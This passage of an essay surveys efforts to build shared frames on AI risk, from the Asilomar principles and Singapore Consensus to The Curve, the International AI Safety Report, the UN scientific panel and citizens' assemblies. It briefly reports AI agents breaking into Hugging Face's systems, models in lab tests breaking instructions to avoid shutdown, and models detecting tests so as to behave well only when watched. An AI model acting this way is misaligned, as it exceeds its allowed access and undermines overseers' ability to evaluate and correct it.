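The best evidence against the organisers' claim comes from a talk at the conference. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had seen no great urgency, and reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" in the five years since. He gave technical progress as the main reason, above all that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". If he was right, opinion had begun to shift before the San Juan conference. The conference probably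 gave researchers who were already uneasy a respectable list of problems and some money to work on them, which is a smaller achievement than the one Conn describes but better supported.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar. The AAAI panel had also met there, partly because biologists had used the site in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and Larry Page among the guests. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who studied AI's present effects on society, also attended, as did representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. In the two days before the conference, researchers with grants from the Puerto Rico programme presented their work.

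The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the principles:

1. They reviewed existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles.
3. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the set heavily.
4. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
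5. They surveyed everyone on each version and kept only what at least 90% supported.

Twenty-three principles survived. They cover research, ethics and longer-term issues.

The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately, so it does not show that anyone supported all twenty-three. If a hundred people voted and a different ten rejected each of the first ten principles, every principle could still pass with at least 90% support, even though every voter had rejected at least one. The real votes were probably less scattered than that.

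The 90% threshold also favors vague wording, because the version of a principle that commits people to less is more likely to reach it. Under the principle on value alignment, for example, highly autonomous systems should "align with human values", with no indication of whose. A proposal with 85% support would have disappeared, although legislators might have found it more useful to know what a large majority wanted and why the rest refused. The institute's account gives no example of a principle that failed.

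The same account does show signatories reading one principle in different ways. The "Capability Caution" principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them. Roman Yampolskiy took this to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle as a scientist but said that it "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might come very soon. He was much more worried about unemployment and about terrorists using AI. Like Waldron's Christians and Kantians, who endorse toleration for different reasons, Weld and Yampolskiy could sign the same principle, but they would probably divide a research budget differently.

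The institute describes the principles as among the most influential of their kind. The California legislature endorsed them in a nonbinding resolution in 2018. But by 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues had found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, many with similar content, so it is hard to trace a later rule to this set.

One principle asks developers to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all signed the principles and went on to lead competing AI companies. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees and leaders of top AI laboratories have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the most advanced work. Such a request would be less necessary if developers had cooperated as the principle asks.

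### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than a hundred people met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from MIRI, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists the participants as individuals whose views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers.

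A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and two professors from Tsinghua, began with a consultation draft that drew on the government-backed International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other sources, including Slattery and colleagues' repository. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text several times. The drafters describe no vote or threshold for agreement, so "consensus" here means what they judged most participants would accept. This is harder to check than Asilomar's 90% threshold.

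The priorities fall under three headings. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it and check it. Control covers monitoring and intervention after release. The document excludes research on AI policy and highlights work that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash is bad for both. That argument helps explain how American and Chinese researchers could agree on a list while their governments were competing.

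The Singapore glossary defines fifteen terms, with a note that the definitions apply only within the document and are not meant to be better than others. Some terms have changed since Puerto Rico. In the glossary, "verification" answers the question "did I build the system right?", and "validation" answers "did I build the right system?" The 2015 priorities used the same two questions, which come from systems engineering, but called the second problem "validity". In the Singapore document, "validity" means how well a test measures what it claims to measure, so a student who read both documents without the glossary could easily confuse the two meanings.

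The definition of "alignment" includes intended behaviour, goals and values, so it covers both of the term's competing meanings. That is enough for a list of research topics, but a law would need to specify one of them.

The organisers met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from thirteen countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth heading, societal resilience, which had been a subsection in 2025. The drafters revised the frame in this way because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

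The document also moved closer to policy. It describes itself as "not a policy document", but it now sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, including child safety and cyber misuse. Its summary says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will achieve little without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". A legislator could fairly read that as a request for rules. Nobody seems to have measured whether either edition has changed what governments or companies fund.

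### The Curve

Most of these meetings tried to produce a text that nearly everyone could sign. The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, produces no text and deliberately invites people who disagree. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), 220 people attended the first edition in 2024. The organisers planned for 250 in October 2025, and about 350 came. The third edition took place on 2–4 October 2026. The speakers announced in the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* (2026) included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two members of Congress, the head of a large trade union, an investment firm's head of AI policy and Joe Allen, a right-wing populist writer who opposes much of what AI companies are doing.

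The organisers encourage people to skip sessions and talk to one another. They favour debates and workshops over lectures, and after most talks participants can question the speaker in a small group. Journalists may apply and normally wear a press badge. Tickets in 2026 cost between $450 and $6,000, with discounts for people who could not afford the full price.

Disagreement at The Curve is limited because the organisers look for people who expect AI to transform society. Someone who thinks the technology is mostly hype is unlikely to get in. In 2025 attendees marked on a poster how big a change they expected from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *The Curve Bends You* that most chose ten, the top of the scale. In 2026 more chose eight or nine, which he considered a step backwards. Any common ground attendees find therefore rests on an assumption that much of the public may not share.

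Participants' accounts are mostly enthusiastic. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), some attendees give their impressions at the organisers' request. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, wrote that the conference helps people in Washington see what technologists in San Francisco see. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, was surprised that leaders on both the left and the right shared her concern about how much AI assistants will know about their users. Sabrina Ross of Meta noticed that pessimists and optimists often start from the same facts and both want companies to be transparent, though the pessimists hope to catch danger early and the optimists to win customers' trust.

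These reports come from people the organisers approached, and they describe impressions from one weekend. Givens herself asked whether shared concerns could lead to shared solutions. Mowshowitz, who wrote on his own blog, was less satisfied in 2026. He had many good conversations, but others repeated old talking points, and he thought some of the more senior guests knew less about the subject.

One session in 2026 came close to doing what a shared frame is meant to do, because the audience could see exactly where the debaters disagreed. Pariser describes two unnamed debaters who agreed that there was a "narrow path" in regulating the pace of AI. Too much regulation could give a government sole control of a very powerful technology, while too little could leave one company or government with the same power. They disagreed about the remedy. One wanted Congress to pass legislation urgently,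 and the other preferred liability and insurance, with regulation only for uninsurable risks.

Agreement about policy has been more fragile. Anton Leicht recounts in *A Coalition For The Future* that many private conversations in 2025 were about a "grand bargain". Supporters of safety rules would get federal regulation of the most advanced models, and people who wanted faster progress would get a federal law overriding many state AI laws. Leicht met few people in these conversations who would have refused the deal. But many participants had fought on opposite sides over a California safety bill the year before, and they did not trust one another to keep to the deal.

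Leicht worried that politics would break the group into factions. Safety advocates might join a broader movement for regulation, people concerned about present harms might join opponents of the technology industry, and supporters of free markets might oppose rules of any kind. In the following weeks he saw evidence for and against this. The statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence divided people, and so did an online quarrel over Anthropic and another Californian law. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, published a conciliatory account of his disagreements with safety advocates, and many of them replied in the same spirit.

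A year later, the main policy question Mowshowitz heard was how to slow AI development if people wanted to. He and Pariser both connect the change in mood to events outside the conference, especially an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Curve may have helped people discuss the incident calmly. There is no good evidence that two years of conversation in Berkeley had changed policy before the incident.

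### Safety and fairness researchers at Stanford

People at The Curve often want different laws. A workshop at Stanford dealt with a division between two research communities, one working on AI safety and the other on the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics of AI. Two Stanford centres and the MINT lab at the Australian National University hosted it. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes the discussion.

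The most promising contribution came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who argued that the formal case for worrying about AI safety is also a case for involving more people in AI's development. Developers usually train a system to maximise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. If the proxy leaves out something people value, a capable system may sacrifice it to raise the score. For example, a hospital might use AI to cut average waiting times without consulting patients who need an interpreter. Their appointments take longer, so the system could improve the average by putting them last. Safety and fairness researchers could both work on this fault, though a safety researcher would call it a badly specified objective and a fairness researcher would call it discrimination against people who had no say.

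Several speakers at the workshop stressed that "alignment" has no accepted definition. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that alignment research wrongly assumes a single set of human desires, which is also a fair criticism of the Asilomar principle. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested that AI should conform to the norms of particular communities, and audience members asked who would decide those norms and how minorities would fare. The workshop at least made explicit a disagreement that the word "alignment" had obscured.

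The centre says that safety research had neglected AI's environmental harms and its democratic control, and that participants were planning further events. It would be fairly easy to check from the two communities' publications whether they cite each other more often as a result.

### What two opposed groups of forecasters agreed on

The joint article from the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams is the best example of a written agreement between people who expect very different futures. Daniel Kokotajlo and Sayash Kapoor discussed their common ground in a three-hour session at The Curve in October 2025. Pariser reports that both thought the coding tasks AI could handle alone might become four times as long within a year. They also accepted that there is a large gap between laboratory progress and use in the wider world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI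 systems build better AI systems with little human help.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, came out on 12 November. The session at The Curve may have contributed to the article, but it was not the only influence, since members of the two groups had already debated one another in public.

The five writers broadly agreed about AI in the near term, and they also agreed on several narrower points. They wrote that AI will matter at least as much as the internet but may go on failing at some mundane tasks for years. They said people should not let AI control critical systems, because nobody has solved alignment. They supported transparency and outside audits, and wanted governments to be able to follow what the industry is doing. They thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

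Several of these points are policies, and the two groups agreed on them without agreeing on what will happen. This supports MacIntyre's observation that people with different foundations can often settle practical cases. The groups' reasons probably differ. Someone who expects self-improving AI within a few years wants audits to catch it, while someone who doubts it can still want them because companies make mistakes with ordinary software. Legislators therefore do not need to wait for a common forecast before they require audits.

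The remaining disagreement is about more than dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the "AI 2027" side, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". Its writers expect a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and produce systems that overturn most arguments about what AI cannot do. Kapoor and Narayanan think such a loop is a long way off, if it ever comes. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

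This disagreement affects policy once a measure is expensive. Audits are cheap enough for both groups to support. But people who don't expect the loop soon are likely to see a ban on self-improving AI, which Bengio urged on panellists throughout The Curve in 2026, as wasteful, while those who do will see it as urgent. The ban would also have to define what it forbids, and Pariser notes that there is no obvious place to draw the line, since AI systems already write code, monitor experiments and sometimes come up with new ones.

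## Official summits and scientific assessments

Only governments can turn a text agreed in private meetings into law. Since 2023, several governments have tried to assess the evidence on AI before debating what to do about it. In the United States, senators held briefings before committees drafted bills. Other governments appointed scientists to describe the risks and told them not to recommend remedies.

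### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, thought that ordinary committee hearings would be too slow for AI. He and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine "AI Insight Forums" for more than 150 guests between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first, along with trade union and civil rights leaders. The later forums covered narrower subjects, such as work, elections, copyright, catastrophic risk and national security.

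At the forums, guests talked to one another behind closed doors while most senators listened, whereas at a hearing senators question witnesses in public. Elizabeth Warren complained that executives were not answering tough questions, and Josh Hawley refused to attend. Schumer told reporters that everyone at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, but Musk and the trade unions probably had different rules in mind.

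The four senators published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. They were most specific about money, proposing at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. On the risks, they encouraged committees to work out when the law should require developers to test a model before release, but did not suggest an answer. The roadmap contains little about what the guests agreed on or disputed, so it was little help to senators who had missed the forums.

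No general AI law followed. Three bills on AI in elections cleared a Senate committee on the day the roadmap came out, but none became law. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without the consent of the person shown. The roadmap had mentioned such images, but teenage victims had campaigned for the law, and its main sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not organised the forums. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that two House members were still circulating a 269-page discussion draft of a broader bill in June 2026.

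Senators may have learned a good deal, though nobody seems to have tested their knowledge before and after. Even well-informed senators would have had to agree on a bill, and Schumer's party lost its Senate majority in November 2024.

### How Bletchley divided the risks

Seven weeks after the first forum, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes four groups of risks that delegates discussed:

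- misuse, mainly by people outside government, such as terrorists
- advances in AI that nobody had expected
- loss of human control over AI
- harm from the spread of AI through society, such as discrimination, job losses and disinformation

Some critics thought the first three crowded out the fourth. The guest list also influenced what people could discuss. Britain had invited China, and discussion of cyberattacks seems to have been limited to non-state attackers, although many people in Washington worried more about the Chinese government. Biological weapons were easier to discuss because every country present had already joined the treaty banning them.

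Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each make their own policies, which might differ with their circumstances and laws. The United States and China could therefore sign without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

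Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. He presented an interim version at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the first full report came out in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi.

### How the safety report works

Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) nominated members of an expert panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that Bengio's team for the first full report had 96 experts, including that panel. The governments could not change the text. Other researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts.

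The writers included sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and judged each source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. AI research moves too fast for journals, so requiring peer review would have excluded much of the recent evidence. Without that requirement, though, readers have to trust the writers' judgement more.

Where experts disagree, the writers try to identify the point of disagreement, such as whether companies should let anyone download their models. Bommasani notes that experts largely agree on judging this by "marginal" risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. They still disagree about how large that risk is now. Their agreement on the standard is a meta-consensus in Dryzek and Niemeyer's sense, and it gives researchers something to measure.

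The writers describe ways of reducing risk, such as testing before release, and how well these work, but make no policy recommendations.

Some governments have adopted the report's terms. The report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning harms to society at large. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among officials and experts. Participants observed that these three categories appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's SB 53 drew partly on the report for the kinds of incident companies must disclose. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, so readers cannot tell who made these observations, but they can check them against the laws.

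### One contested risk, from 2023 to 2026

Loss of control is the risk experts disagree about most openly. The first full report defines it as a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report considers separately whether systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they will use that ability, either because someone tells them to or because their goals have gone wrong. A sceptic can therefore say which of the two steps seems unlikely.

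| | Systems of the day | Future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley delegates, November 2023 | Fairly easy to control and no existential risk | Governments should define which decisions to keep from AI |
| First full report, January 2025 | Broad agreement that they could not cause a loss of control | Some experts think it implausible within several years, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention |
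| Second full report, February 2026 | Still not capable of it, but better at working alone and more often able to tell a test from real use | Experts still disagree about how likely it is |
| UN panel, July 2026 | Sometimes break their instructions, and in laboratory tests have done so to avoid being shut down | No scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions |

Because the definition hardly changed between the two full reports, readers can see that the evidence changed. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test, which makes reassuring results less informative. The UN panel's executive summary does not repeat the earlier assurance about existing systems, but this does not show that the panel rejected it, since the summary is shorter and covers a much wider subject.

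In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call this a loss of control. Under the report's definition it was not one, because OpenAI contained the agents. Such behaviour would still matter in a more capable system that could not be contained. People who use the definition can discuss that possibility without first arguing about the label.

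The reports are less helpful on why experts disagree about how likely the risks are. A legislator learns that some experts consider loss of control likely, but not how many do, or whether those experts know of evidence that the others have overlooked.

### Paris

Governments received the first full report twelve days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and added innovation and investment to its agenda. President Macron announced €109 billion in private funding for AI in France.

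RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* is a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended. He recalls that the new report was discussed in a back room, and that companies' safety plans were presented in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for them. From the opening address on, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and they said little about present harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh was plainly disappointed, but the speech by US Vice-President J. D. Vance supports his main point. Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

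About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain wanted more clarity about global governance and more attention to national security. The *Times*, cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that the Americans had demanded beforehand that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the UN. Many observers suspected that the Americans also disliked its language on diversity.

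Neither government said that Bengio's team had got the evidence wrong. They disagreed with other countries about the purpose of the summit, which a scientific report cannot settle. Ministers can learn from a report that experts are divided over loss of control, but not whether to spend two days discussing that or investment. Bommasani contrasts Vance's speech with one that his predecessor, Kamala Harris, gave in Britain during the Bletchley summit, calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". In the fifteen months between the speeches, Americans had elected a different president, but the evidence had not become more reassuring.

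The word "safety" then began to disappear from official names. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of such bodies replaced the word with "measurement, evaluation and science". The British and American institutes kept testing models, so counting uses of the word would underestimate official interest in safety.

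The second report had less American support than the first. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back it.

### The UN panel

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the most dangerous AI systems needed a separate process, because discussing them alongside issues such as diversity and investment would produce vague texts and annoy everyone. The UN chose a much broader approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would assess opportunities as well as risks, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings.

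More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's forty places, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that their work would help leaders move "from competing claims to shared facts", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

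The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" in its preliminary report of July 2026. The panel's members say they broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. They wrote the report, their first assessment, in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

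Loss of control is one of many subjects in the report, which also covers health care, farming, jobs, children's safety and the environment. The panel pays particular attention to countries that use AI but do not build it. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and warns that most governments depend on systems they cannot inspect or fully adapt. An official from Senegal or Paraguay would find more of their concerns in the report than in the Bletchley Declaration.

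Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. Some of the panel's passages still come close to recommending policies. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may not have it until it is too late to act. This claim is factual and probably true, but a minister who accepts it has a reason to regulate early. The panel also writes that the benefits of AI depend on investment in skills and institutions, which a finance minister could easily read as a request for funding.

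*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) objects that the report leaves unclear what independence means for the panel and how it will be secured and demonstrated. Governments had already argued about the panel's independence. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

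### Did delegates in Geneva use the assessment?

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the programme for the first morning, allots an hour to the panel's findings before two hours of statements from governments. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Many had probably drafted their speeches before they could read the report.

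The dialogue's organisers used the report at a press briefing. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), the president of the General Assembly quoted the report's conclusion that countries need sustained investment to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the dialogue, told reporters that "we already have the scientific evidence".

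There is much less evidence that national delegations used the panel's report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's speaker called for a credible, independent scientific baseline, which is an argument for having such a panel. The American speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and help with building capacity. All three could have taken these positions without reading the report.

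UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short official account, lists four areas of emerging convergence from the co-chairs' conclusions: AI's promise and wider implications, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The first includes the idea that countries need capacity and not just access to AI, which is also one of the panel's main findings. But governments had already put capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, while most other groups had put safety first. The account does not mention the panel or its warning that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do. Delegates seem to have agreed more easily on the findings that matched what governments already wanted.

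Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more positive. Some thought the panel had helped the UN to move beyond capacity-building and discuss safety and security. They also saw different international meetings converge on similar lists of risks, partly because the UN report and the International AI Safety Report cover the same problems. But Bengio both led the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel, and at least four other people worked on both reports: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Some of the convergence therefore comes from the same experts repeating their own list of risks.

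Nobody seems to have counted how many delegations cited the panel. The second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, would be a better test because governments should have had more time with the evidence. It would be especially informative to see whether any cite a finding that is inconvenient for their own policy. Some people have proposed adding a citizens' track.

### One dialogue with two names

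The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, agreed in September 2026 to talk directly about AI. After President Trump met President Xi, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side said both countries had agreed to the term. The Chinese government said it valued the American use of the term, but a Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (September 2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

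The two names suggest different agendas. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" should concern systems far more capable than people, while an "AI Dialogue" could cover almost anything, including chips and trade. The difference may be useful, because each government can describe the talks to its own public in the terms it prefers. The trappers and zoologists in Berkeley worked together on similarly loose terms.

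The incident channel needs to be defined more precisely, because an official on each side has to decide when to use it. If Chinese agents broke into an American company and the Chinese official did not report it because no superintelligence was involved, the Americans might take the silence for concealment. GCSP's commentary offers a possible list of reportable events, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and a significant loss of control. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues, which suggests that agreeing on definitions is feasible, at least between two American states.

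According to the same commentary, the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The heading describes these as risks "nobody disputes", but the text describes the fourth as the most debated and the hardest to define. Agreement on the first two may be enough to start with. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. They could do this without settling whether superintelligence is coming.

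### Whether AI needs its own climate panel

The obvious model for an AI assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors based on expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors try to reach agreement by discussion rather than voting. Their drafts go through several rounds of outside review. Finally, governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

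The main political advantage of the IPCC model is that once governments have approved a summary, they are not supposed to reopen the science when they negotiate a treaty. Bommasani links the panel's six reports to the major climate agreements, including those of Kyoto and Paris. The governments at the Paris AI summit had approved nothing in Bengio's report, so they could ignore it without contradicting themselves. Approving the science does not guarantee that a government will stay in a treaty, though. The United States has twice announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

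The IPCC also defines terms such as "likely" numerically, in this case as a probability of at least 66%. When the AI safety report says that some experts consider loss of control "likely", one reader may think of 60% and another of 95%. Fixed definitions would prevent that misunderstanding, although a number for an unprecedented risk might look more reliable than it is.

The strongest objection to copying the whole procedure is that it is slow. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, according to CFR. The UN's AI panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The trend may not last, but a summary that took years to negotiate would describe systems that few people still used.

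A search for consensus can also lead authors to understate extreme outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but these figures left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not know enough to estimate it. A planner who looked only at the range would have missed the most worrying possibility. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so the problem could be worse for AI.

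Evidence about AI is also harder to get. Researchers around the world can measure sea temperatures, but AI companies hold much of the information about how their systems behave and what precautions they take. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe complained that outsiders can see little beyond what companies choose to publish.

Some compromises fall between the IPCC's line-by-line approval and a report that governments can ignore. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups report twice a year, with special reports on urgent topics. A separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, so a government that objected could put its view on record without delaying or weakening the text. The UN panel has adopted part of this approach, with an annual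 report and shorter briefs in between. Annual reports, fixed terms for likelihood and signed dissents seem worth having, but it probably isn't worth requiring line-by-line approval from 193 governments, two of which voted against appointing the panel's members.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks the AI field also lacks a way to form scientific consensus, which he distinguishes from summarising existing evidence. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to provide one. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. He wrote before the UN panel took shape and doubted it would survive American opposition.

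He suggests three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets throughout the year, a call for conference papers that aim to resolve disputes, and debates on contested questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The surveys would be particularly useful because they could show whether researchers agreed more by the end, or at least disagreed on fewer questions.

Bommasani separates evidence from policy and deliberately leaves out whether governments should regulate AI. One of his examples is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to use "state of the art" tests. Researchers could try to agree on which tests measure what they are meant to measure, and what each costs to run. Legislators would still have to decide how much cost to impose on companies.

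His other example is the threshold that determines which models a law covers. Some researchers support using the amount of computation used in training, some think it is a poor guide to risk, and others would accept it only in combination with other measures. Governments are already using or considering computation thresholds despite this disagreement. According to GCSP's commentary, South Korea uses a figure of around 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, a Chinese framework has a tier near the same figure, and the American discussion draft is intended to set a comparable one.

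Some object that AI researchers are too divided to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. The "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams jointly called for better monitoring of the industry, which gives his argument some support. Others say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He answers that researchers already submit papers on AI policy to NeurIPS, and that questions such as which tests to trust depend on their expertise.

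Bommasani has a weaker answer on conflicts of interest. The AI industry helps fund NeurIPS, employs many of its attendees and has people in the conference's leadership. He thinks the conference could manage these conflicts much as it does in peer review, where researchers do not judge their colleagues' papers. But a threshold affects every large AI company at once, so excluding everyone with an interest would remove many of the people who know most about the subject. The conference could publish the answers of industry and university researchers separately, which would at least show whether the two groups disagreed.

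Even a failed attempt at consensus could help legislators. If NeurIPS reported that researchers were still split three ways over computation, a committee about to write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law would know it was making a political choice and could plan to review the threshold.

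## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Researchers can estimate what a rule would cost and which AI models it would cover, but they have no special authority over how much risk or cost the public should accept. Some organisers therefore put questions about AI to randomly selected members of the public. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, describes them as broadly representative groups who meet to weigh evidence. An assembly ends with recommendations its members have voted on, while a deliberative poll ends with a second survey, so participants don't have to agree on anything. Ordinary polls survey people who may never have thought about the subject. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that such polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge different proposals.

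### Who writes the frame

Until the final vote, citizens' assemblies follow much the same steps as the deliberative polls on Texas electricity. Participants are randomly selected, receive a briefing, meet in moderated small groups and question competing experts. Organisers usually choose volunteers who together resemble the population in age, sex and education. Ideally, people with opposing views have checked the briefing.

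Participants get the shared frame mainly from the briefing, which the organisers usually draft. In a deliberative poll, the organisers also write the proposals that participants rate, so participants can reject all of them but cannot add their own. Members of an assembly usually choose the issues and write the proposals themselves, but only after hearing from experts the organisers picked.

Suppose Ruth and Omar's committee pays for an assembly on "AI safety", and Omar's staff write the briefing. Forty citizens read about misread medical scans and cars that brake for shadows, and they recommend better testing of hospital software. They share a frame and have used it sensibly, but nobody has told them about the problem that worries Ruth.

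### Meta's forum on chatbots

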